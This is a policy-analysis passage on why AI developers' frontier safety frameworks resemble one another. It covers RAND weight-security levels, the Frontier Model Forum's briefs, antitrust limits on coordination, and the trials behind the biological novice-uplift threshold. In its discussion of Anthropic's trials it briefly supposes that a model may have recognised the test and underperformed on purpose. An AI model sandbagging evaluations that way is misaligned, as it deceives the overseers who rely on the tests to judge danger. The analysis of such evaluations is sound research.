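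Companies borrow more openly when they write about protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, sorts security measures into numbered levels by how capable an attacker they should withstand, from opportunistic thieves to the most determined state operations.

At least three of the twelve frameworks explicitly draw on this report. Google DeepMind uses security levels "in line with the RAND framework", according to passages METR quotes. Magic bases its planned measures on the report's recommendations, and Microsoft lists the report by title among the best practices it follows. Of the three, only Google DeepMind attaches RAND's levels to its own thresholds. In version 3.0 of its framework, it recommends level 2 for its biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds and level 3 for a model that accelerates AI research. It recommends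 level 4 for a model that fully automates such research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

G42 also has numbered security levels, from 1 to 4, and the passage METR quotes doesn't attribute them to anyone. They may come from RAND, from Google DeepMind or from the common practice of numbering levels. G42's numbers don't clearly correspond to Google DeepMind's. At G42's level 2, theft even by a state-sponsored group should be highly unlikely. Google DeepMind assigns its level 2 to the first dangerous capabilities on its list and reserves higher levels for automated research.

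Attribution makes shared security standards much easier to interpret than shared biological thresholds. Google DeepMind and Magic both cite RAND, so readers can treat their agreement on security as two companies relying on one report, and can judge that report for themselves. Microsoft names no source for its biological scale, so readers can see its resemblance to OpenAI's 2023 text only by comparing the two documents.

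## What did the Frontier Model Forum coordinate?

Six of the eight companies that published a biological threshold about novices belong to one industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which openly aims for common thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published thresholds about novices before the Forum issued any advice on safety frameworks, so the idea can't have come from the Forum's publications. The Forum probably had more influence on the outline and the list of risks that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft adopted in their first frameworks, but the extent of that influence is hard to establish because the members' discussions are private.

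### Members, money and working groups

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before governments announced the Seoul commitments, according to the list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented record of safety work, and intends to contribute.

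The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Forum as an "industry-supported" nonprofit and lists revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Each member company has one seat on the board. Most directors run policy, public affairs or responsible AI at their companies, so they are likely to have a say in their employers' frameworks.

The Forum's founders also helped pay for a separate $12 million research fund, which the Forum has managed since 2025. One grant went to SecureBio for the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, so the founders' money contributed to the only biological test that OpenAI and Anthropic clearly share.

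Two of the Frontier Model Forum's working programmes deal with thresholds. In the biology programme, members' staff and outside biosafety experts met bi-monthly to discuss threat models, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page lists "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds in the biological domain" as one aim. The other programme covers frameworks as a whole, and its aims, listed in the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, include standardised evaluation protocols.

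### What the Forum published, and when

| Date | The Forum | Its members' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Four companies launch it | None yet |
| September to December 2023 | First brief, on red-teaming (October) | Anthropic and OpenAI publish |
| May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join | Google DeepMind publishes |
| November 2024 | Brief on the components of a framework | |
| February 2025 | Brief on types of threshold | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft publish |
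| April to June 2025 | Brief on biosafety thresholds (May), report on risks and thresholds (June) | OpenAI revises (April) |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Eight briefs and reports on other subjects, from January | Google DeepMind and Anthropic revise their biological wording |

*Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2024, described "a preliminary consensus among member firms" about how to structure a framework. Only half of those firms had published one. The other three, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had therefore joined an agreement about what belongs in a framework three months before they published their own.

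In that brief, the Forum advised companies to cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The Seoul commitments do not specifically require frameworks to address either risk, so Amazon, Meta and Microsoft may plausibly have taken their choice of risks from the brief. They could also have taken it from the three older frameworks, which the Forum had consulted.

Members didn't follow all of the Forum's advice. The Forum treated a commitment to restrict development until safeguards are ready as a key requirement of the Seoul commitments and part of every existing framework, but METR found no condition for halting development in Amazon's framework. The Forum also wanted companies to explain their thresholds and, as appropriate, disclose how outside experts had contributed, but few have done either in any detail.

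Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) shows a member influencing the Forum. The brief includes a category of "outcome-based" thresholds, and its only source for the category is an announcement Meta had made four days earlier. The Forum's staff either wrote quickly or already knew Meta's plans, and in either case they adapted their scheme to include what a member had decided to do.

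In November 2024, the Forum found no broad consensus on autonomous systems. By June 2025, its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) listed advanced autonomous behaviour as a third area of emerging consensus, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

In 2026 the Forum turned mostly to narrower questions. In February it published a technical report on managing advanced cyber risks within frameworks, and in July it published briefs on testing models in several languages and on AI agents that use biological tools. None of the titles suggests a revised biological threshold.

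### The May 2025 consensus statement

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (12 May 2025) is the fullest evidence of agreement on biology. The Forum based it on discussions among its members and "the wider biosafety community", and a footnote adds that people from academia, industry and government took part. The brief doesn't name them, give their number or report whether anyone disagreed.

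The Forum claimed to describe the frameworks "published to date", but its supporting list contains only its own six members, while METR's list already had eleven companies that March. The consensus is therefore among the Forum's members, with general support from experts whom readers can't identify.

Its central sentence also resembles one member's text much more than the others. The Forum's threshold concerns "individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats". Anthropic's threshold, in the October 2024 policy that the Forum links to, concerned "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds in obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". None of the other five members' thresholds, as the Forum quotes them, lists those three verbs together. The most likely explanation is that someone started from Anthropic's sentence and made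 it general enough for every member.

A few paragraphs later, the Forum restated the threshold in a way that changes its meaning. A model crosses the restated threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need to create a biological threat, whereas the original requires it to significantly enable the novice. A model that halved the time a novice needs without changing the chance of success would meet the restated version, but perhaps not the original.

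The Forum did not settle how much uplift is "significant" or which baseline to use, and it warned that a baseline tied to a fixed year may prove too rigid as other sources of risk change. Its June report shows that the members' baselines differed even more than their thresholds suggest. Microsoft's threshold stated no baseline, but elsewhere its framework compared a model with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta counted only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models.

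The Forum concluded that the question would benefit from "harmonized practices". More than a year later its members still hadn't harmonised them.

The Forum advised developers to combine several evaluations, because a single result is unlikely to be enough to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. It suggested looking for five abilities in which the model significantly outperforms other resources, and matched these abilities to types of test.

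| Ability | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|
| Generating or assessing ideas for a biological threat | Red-teaming with biosafety experts, or uplift studies |
| Helping to acquire materials and equipment | Uplift studies |
| Helping to design and formulate a weapon, for example by troubleshooting protocols | Uplift studies |
| Helping to release or deploy it | Uplift studies |
| Carrying out biological research autonomously | Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks |

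The Forum set no pass marks and didn't say how many of the five abilities a model must have, so two members could follow the advice, test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. It also treated the threshold mainly as a reason to assess further or add safeguards, since a novice with good instructions would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. This was a modest agreement, and none of the six had to change its framework to make it.

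### Did the Forum record agreement or produce it?

The brief mostly recorded existing agreement. All six members had published a biological threshold before it came out, and the Forum reproduced their texts in an appendix. It is harder to tell whether earlier meetings had made those texts more alike.

Comparing the thresholds by date gives little sign that the Forum made them more alike. Only Anthropic's first policy predates everything the Forum published, since OpenAI's came two months after the red-teaming brief. But the Forum didn't publish its first brief on frameworks until November 2024. By then, OpenAI's 2023 text already covered people with basic training, and Anthropic's covered people with basic scientific backgrounds. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft later wrote about non-experts, people of low or moderate skill, and people of medium skill, respectively. These later thresholds are no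 closer to one another than the two earlier ones were.

Revisions after May 2025 didn't consistently move developers' thresholds towards the consensus text either. Google DeepMind came closer by adding an explicit baseline, but its revised threshold also covered actors with medium resources and measured expected harm. Anthropic dropped its baseline. In December, Amazon still used the threshold that the Forum had quoted.

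OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework is the best evidence that the Forum did coordinate thresholds. OpenAI removed the clause about experts from its High threshold, leaving only the part about novices, and added a comparison with the tools of 2021. Both changes brought the threshold closer to the statement the Forum published a month later, and OpenAI's staff could have discussed thresholds with the other members beforehand. But OpenAI may equally have simplified its framework for its own reasons, and it didn't adopt Anthropic's baseline year.

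The brief's wording is a poor guide to what the Forum coordinated. Under competition law, a trade body is safer describing what companies already do than announcing an agreement between them, so it has good reason to write that it "highlights emerging industry consensus" even if its meetings created that consensus.

### Members and non-members

Forum members' frameworks resemble one another more than non-members' do. All six members have a novice-style biological threshold, but only two of the six non-members with published frameworks, G42 and Magic, have one. Five members' frameworks include all nine elements on METR's list, and Amazon's includes eight. G42's is the only non-member framework with all nine.

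If the eight novice-style thresholds had fallen at random among the twelve companies, the chance that every member would have one is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}}{\binom{12}{8}} = \frac{15}{495} \approx 0.03.$$

The top of the fraction is the number of ways to place the two remaining thresholds among the six non-members, and the bottom is the number of ways to place eight among all twelve companies. A 3% probability means the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't show that membership caused it. Companies that meet the Forum's entry criteria would probably have fuller frameworks than the rest even if they never met.

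xAI offers the fairest comparison, because it is a large American developer of general-purpose models. Its test of how often a model refuses dangerous questions is unlike any member's threshold, which fits the idea that belonging to the Forum matters. NVIDIA is rich enough to follow any of the Forum's advice and published after most of it, yet has no capability thresholds. But it is mainly a chipmaker, and may have seen less need for them. Naver's framework, from 2024, predates the Forum's advice.

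Companies evidently did not need to belong to the Forum to write a threshold about non-experts. Magic, a non-member, published one in mid-2024, before the Forum had issued anything on frameworks. The Forum's November brief then cited Magic's policy as one of four examples, so a non-member contributed to the members' "preliminary consensus". G42, also a non-member, wrote a threshold about people with little biology training. Both companies could, however, read what members had published.

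Nobody can check whether members' thresholds grew more alike after they joined, because there are no published thresholds from before they joined to compare. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were members from the start and published their frameworks afterwards, and Amazon and Meta had not published one when they joined.

The Forum hasn't released minutes, attendance lists or early drafts, which would help more than any of these comparisons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed discussion of how a novice might make a weapon could help a novice do so. Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Two members could therefore change their policies in response to the same unpublished finding, and outsiders would see only that the policies had changed together.

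### What rivals may agree on

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn price fixing, market allocation and bare limits on output without examining their effects. When a restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

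A good motive doesn't justify an agreement that only limits output. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The first looks like an output restriction, and the second looks like an ordinary joint project.

Sharing technical information about threats carries less antitrust risk than discussing model capabilities, release dates, deployment conditions or technical standards. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the two federal competition agencies said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. That statement covered threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans.

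A common biological threshold could be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the companies agree to. Six companies are probably acting lawfully if they publish a shared definition of danger and each decides separately how to respond. If they also agreed that none would release a model past the threshold until all had certain safeguards, they would be jointly setting conditions for deployment. This legal risk may help explain why the Forum's briefs describe practices and leave each decision to the developer, though the members may also have disagreed.

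Loupia (2026) recalls in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that the EU fined carmakers for agreeing not to do better than emissions rules required. AI developers would risk similar penalties if they agreed not to set safety thresholds stricter than a modest common one.

### The 2026 calls to coordinate pace

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow frontier AI development until safety research could catch up. He proposed, among other steps, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. Holland & Knight suggest that these companies could agree on checkpoints. Under such a checkpoint, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass specified alignment checks before anyone developed or deployed it further. That would turn capability thresholds from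 separate company policies into a joint rule. Amodei accepted that some of the coordination he wants would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

Companies have taken different positions on whether they need a legal exemption to cooperate. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief said the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. Both accounts can be true if the talks cover safety measures and not pace. The Asianet Newsable article also mentions a narrower Senate proposal, which would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts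 by Chinese companies to extract data.

Few competition specialists seem to want an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new rivals. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. It didn't name the experts or give a count.

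Guidance would not remove the risk of private lawsuits. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) covers a suit over an alleged joint slowdown. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the plan for that stalled inside the Trump administration. These details come from unnamed sources, although OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working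 on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Useful coordination, or companies setting their own standard?

A company that adopts a strict threshold alone may delay a model and lose customers to a rival that releases a similar one. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reserved some freedom to relax safeguards if others released comparable models without them. Google DeepMind wrote that the social value of some protections is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". If developers coordinated on a common rule, each would have less reason to use that freedom.

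Shared definitions would also help outsiders compare companies. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, from late 2026, is one example. The framework rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy they are to use and discover. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The biological threshold has had no such test, although a test matters more there because developers' decisions to release a model can depend on that threshold.

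The main objection is that the companies would decide how much danger the public should accept from their own products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts, who favoured some guidance, warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A body that needs every member's consent will also find it easiest to endorse what its members already do, as the Forum did in May 2025.

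The objection is much stronger for decisions about acceptable risk than for decisions about test methods. Developers know how their models behave and can usefully agree on how to run an uplift study or define a novice. They have no special authority to decide how much added risk of a biological attack is tolerable, and a stricter answer would cost them money. The Forum conceded much of this in June 2025, when it wrote that decisions about acceptable risk require public debate and input from many groups. The planned Standards Authority would have no government oversight, and the published accounts of it don't explain who outside the companies would take part in those decisions.

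## How much independent evidence lies behind the biological uplift threshold?

Researchers have tested in several trials whether AI models help people plan or carry out biological work. These trials can't have produced the novice-uplift threshold, because company policies already included the idea when the first controlled trials appeared in January 2024. The trials also share more people and funding than a list of them would suggest. Together with older work on biological terrorism, they make the danger plausible, but none of this evidence shows how much uplift is too much.

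### What the trials measured

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND exercise in which teams planned imaginary attacks. Within days, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a test of GPT-4. Anthropic has run trials with its own models since 2025. Two more studies came out in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory.

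| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 12 main teams of three | Write an attack plan in seven weeks | 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Answer questions about creating a biological threat | "At most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small samples | Write laboratory protocols | Scores 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5, with no intervals |
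| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Solve biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Complete laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% without a model (p = 0.759) |

RAND's result is weak evidence that the models of the time gave no help. Only four of the twelve main teams worked without a model. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the 95% interval for the effect of having a model runs from plans roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

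The exercise also provides very little evidence about novices. RAND wanted each main team to include someone with relevant biology experience. Two extra teams had little knowledge of biology, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. Both had a model, but RAND ran no matching team with only the internet, so we can't tell whether the model helped them.

The partners in the exercise described its results differently. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that helped design and run it, wrote in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the science. He called this finding preliminary. RAND's final report emphasised a score that combined the two sides, on which teams with and without a model did not differ significantly. With so few teams,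 a different measure or a few revised marks could easily change the main finding.

OpenAI's trial was larger and did include people with little training. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. The post's title overstates the result, since OpenAI found a small advantage for the GPT-4 group but did not consider it large enough to be conclusive.

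That judgement depended on a statistical choice. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that critics objected to a correction OpenAI had applied, without which the results would have been statistically significant. Researchers use such corrections when they make many comparisons, because some will look significant by luck. With $m$ independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

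$$1 - 0.95^m,$$

or about 40% for ten comparisons. A correction reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect, and in a safety test a miss may be the more expensive error. OpenAI seems to have had this in mind when it described the method as a possible "tripwire". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, setting it off would mean that the company needed to investigate further.

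Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models also reported no significant uplift, from a planning exercise that the company ran itself.

Anthropic's trials are harder to interpret. The two ratios in the table, which Anterola and colleagues collected from the company's reports, suggest that its models were becoming steadily more helpful, but Anthropic judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it led to more critical errors. The differences may be noise, or the newer model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Anterola and colleagues also describe these as expert trials, so the ratios may be better evidence about the higher biological threshold than about the one for novices. Anthropic has run separate trials with novices, and Zhang and colleagues report that notable uplift in those trials contributed to the company's decision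 to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also report that earlier uplift studies had around 8 to 10 participants.

### Better answers, but not more finished experiments

The two studies of February 2026 used similar models from mid-2025 but produced very different results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

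Hong and colleagues tested whether this kind of knowledge was enough in practice. They recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The other half had the internet but no AI. Neither group received protocols or technical guidance. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials.

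Only nine people finished the core sequence of three tasks, four with a model and five without. In cell culture, 68.8% of the novices with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and a larger share of the novices with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The novices with models struggled most with assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

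So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit as well as values above the factor of 2 that Anthropic uses as a warning sign, although Anthropic applies its factor to written protocols and not to laboratory work.

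This is still the best public evidence on novices. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. But the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they had access to models that developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

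A newer trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Beam's developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but it can't by itself show that neither helps, because both groups could be doing much better than people without AI. The baseline will also shift as rival models improve.

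### The same experts in several trials

Some of the five trials in the table share contributors, so they are not five independent checks on the same danger. Of the 45 researchers who played attackers for RAND, 18 came from Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI built its long-form questions about biological threats with the same consultancy. Ella Guest, who wrote RAND's report with two others, later helped with Hong and colleagues' trial.

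That trial also had close links to the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, one of its three funders, had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues thank staff from all six Forum members for help with design and operations. They state that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. One of the trial's two senior authors works at METR, which originally proposed safety frameworks.

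Three researchers from SecureBio helped Hong and colleagues and also co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' study. Hong and colleagues used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as one of the benchmarks for choosing their models, and Zhang and colleagues included it among the question sets they gave to novices. Two of the three researchers, and the METR author, informally reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the evidence for governments.

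Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, and it probably affects the choice of questions more than the answers. Hong and colleagues' main result was not what supporters of a novice threshold would have predicted, and their blinding would have made it hard for anyone to steer the outcome. But if the same specialists believe the main danger is a novice with a chatbot, several trials will study novices, and few will study trained biologists or attacks that don't need much biology. The number of trials about novices is therefore poor evidence that novices are the main danger.

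### The threshold came before the trials

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, covered models that make catastrophic misuse easier. OpenAI's framework, from that December, covered models that help someone with basic training create a biological threat. The RAND and OpenAI trials came out in January 2024, so their published results can't have been the basis for either document.

However, RAND's teams worked with models from the summer of 2023, which AI companies had made available to the researchers, so some developers may have heard early results. Casagrande's statement shows that at least one partner was willing to describe preliminary findings. But those findings gave little reason to write a threshold about novices, because the models had not significantly improved the science in the plans.

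Research with human participants also began before January 2024. Hong and colleagues count *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?*, by Soice and colleagues, among the public studies that used them. It appeared in June 2023, so a company drafting a policy that summer could have read it. Mouton and colleagues still described the idea that models could help attackers as "concern and speculation" and presented their own work as an initial test of it.

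Google DeepMind, Magic, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and G42 published their thresholds after January 2024, so they could have learned from the trials. But the published trials had found little or no uplift, so they probably weren't the reason these companies adopted a threshold for it. The companies could still reasonably adopt one, because a threshold is a commitment about future models, and a finding that current models are not dangerous doesn't count against it.

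The idea must therefore have come from somewhere else, and there are three plausible sources.

The developers' private testing is one possible source of evidence. Mouton and colleagues list OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 and the Senate testimony that Anthropic's chief executive gave that July among the documents that had raised the concern. Both companies were discussing the danger in public before either had a framework, and both could test their models before anyone else. If their private tests led them to the threshold, the evidence would be real, but outsiders couldn't check it.

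The biosecurity literature is another shared source. In a paper first posted in June 2023, Jonas Sandbrink distinguished the risks of language models from those of specialised biological design tools. As Anterola and colleagues summarise it, language models mainly lower informational barriers, while design tools affect the biological agents themselves. Many frameworks draw a similar line between novices who make known weapons and experts who make new ones. The Frontier Model Forum cites the paper in support of its consensus threshold, and so do four accounts of the risk, by Mouton, Hong, Zhang and Anterola, each with colleagues. These five sources, which seem to agree about the danger, therefore all draw on one author's analysis.

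The third possibility is that the same small group of experts advised several companies and may also have tested the models or written the literature.

The underlying idea is older than any of these sources. Specialists had long argued that groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, failed to make effective biological weapons because they didn't understand the organisms they were working with. Anyone who knew this argument and used a chatbot that could explain biology might have thought of novice uplift. Several companies could have reached the idea separately this way, but they would all have relied on the same account of why past attackers failed.

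### A plausible danger, but no measured line

There is reasonably strong evidence that novices could become dangerous with AI, but that is different from evidence about how much help should make a developer act. Models score well above experts on tests of practical virology, and novices who use the models answer difficult questions far more accurately. Anterola and colleagues also cite recent work in which AI systems guide laboratory procedures or plan gene-editing experiments for people without specialist training. None of that work shows a novice producing a weapon.

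The historical record can support either side. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. A knowledgeable AI assistant could raise these numbers considerably if would-be attackers failed for lack of knowledge, but much less if they lacked materials, money or interest, or feared that the police would catch them. Mouton and colleagues quote earlier researchers who attributed much of the difficulty to limited means and the need to avoid detection.

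The trials provide almost no evidence of the second kind. To place a threshold, a developer would need to know how the risk of an attack grows as a model gives more help, which no trial has measured. The developer would also need to know how much additional risk people should accept, which no trial could settle. Anthropic does give a number, a factor of 2, but a doubling could be trivial or disastrous, depending on how likely an attempt was to succeed before and how many people try.

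### Why the evidence doesn't support a number

Anterola and colleagues set out to derive a numerical minimum for biology and ended by explaining why they couldn't. They treat an attack as a series of stages, such as planning, acquiring materials, producing a weapon and delivering it. If $p_i$ is the chance of completing stage $i$ after completing all the earlier ones, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

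A model that makes one stage certain can therefore multiply the overall chance by at most $1/p_i$. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and a 2% chance of completing everything after that, for an overall chance of 1%. Perfect help with planning raises the total only to 2%. Similarly, in Hong and colleagues' trial, the novices with models did better at cell culture but didn't finish the whole sequence more often.

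The formula can also make an attack look harder than it is. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker may have several routes through a stage, and needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent and route $r$ has a chance $q_r$ of working, the chance of completing the stage is

$$p_{\text{stage}} = 1 - \prod_r (1 - q_r).$$

Two routes that each work 10% of the time together give a 19% chance of getting through, so a test that covers only one would underestimate the risk.

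Researchers need values for each stage to turn these formulas into a threshold, but they have almost none for biology. In cybersecurity, they can check estimates against records of real break-ins and test AI models on practice networks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that researchers can only guess the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success, and they have almost no real cases against which to test the resulting risk model.

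Existing tests can't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no test that specialists across companies accept, that covers every stage of an attack, and that the best models haven't already mastered. OpenAI's long-form questions no longer distinguish between new models, which all score near the maximum. Models can still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it covers mainly one stage. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process, but other researchers can't repeat them.

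Even a careful summary can make this evidence look more up to date than it is. Anterola and colleagues' results table lists RAND's finding beside GPT-4o, with a release date of August 2024, but RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and published before GPT-4o existed.

The researchers describe what a numerical threshold might look like once better data exist. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would reach the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, it increased the chance of success by more than a factor fixed in advance. Only help with the most difficult stages would count: acquiring materials, formulating a weapon and delivering it. The researchers suggest Anthropic's factor of 2 as an example. If they kept it, the common standard would use a number that one company chose without publishing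 a calculation of the harm it implies.

Expert estimates can also be unreliable. Before Hong and colleagues' results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core sequence without a model and 27% would with one. In the trial, 6.6% finished without a model and 5.2% with one. One imprecise trial doesn't prove the experts wrong about the effect of AI, but they clearly overestimated how well novices would do.

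Developers could draw a different threshold from the law. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people. Anterola and colleagues note that the biological thresholds they studied concern far larger attacks. The trials do not show which scale is right, because that depends on how much harm a society will tolerate.

### The case for acting without the evidence

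A developer may still have good reason to set a biological threshold before the evidence is conclusive, because conclusive evidence might take the form of an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

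A simple expected-cost calculation captures the argument for precaution. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives novices serious help, $B$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding when

$$pB > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B}.$$

If a safeguard would prevent harm a thousand times greater than the burden it imposes, it is justified when the probability of that harm is above 0.1%. A developer who reasons this way would add safeguards if it couldn't dismiss the possibility of uplift, even if no trial had shown it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards for this reason.

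The calculation supports having a threshold more than it supports any particular one. With $B$ large enough, it would justify safeguards on much weaker models, and perhaps on search engines, so it doesn't explain why a company sets its threshold at help for novices, or at "significant" help. The burden on the developer also varies. It is almost nothing while no model has reached the threshold, but treating a model as having reached it can mean refusing legitimate questions from biologists and delaying a release.

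Precaution also makes decisions depend on the quality of the tests. A developer can rule out serious uplift only with a test that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail. Once every new model scores near the maximum on questions about biological knowledge, those questions can no longer rule out serious uplift, even if the models make novices no more successful in a laboratory. Companies may then add safeguards at about the same time because they have run out of informative tests, and an outsider could mistake this for several independent findings of danger.

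A precautionary threshold could also direct attention to the wrong people. Anterola and colleagues observe that many current evaluations concentrate on novices, which makes it hard to track how much models help experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more in practice, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If this is also true of attackers, a company could carefully monitor how much its models help novices and still miss a more serious increase in how much they help experts.

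## Do shared evaluators and contractors pull the thresholds together?

A small group of specialists builds many of the tests that developers use to decide whether a model has reached a biological threshold. Sharing tests has made the thresholds more alike in practice, but it can't explain their similar wording. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their thresholds about novices more than a year before SecureBio published the most widely shared test in 2025.

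### Who tests whose models

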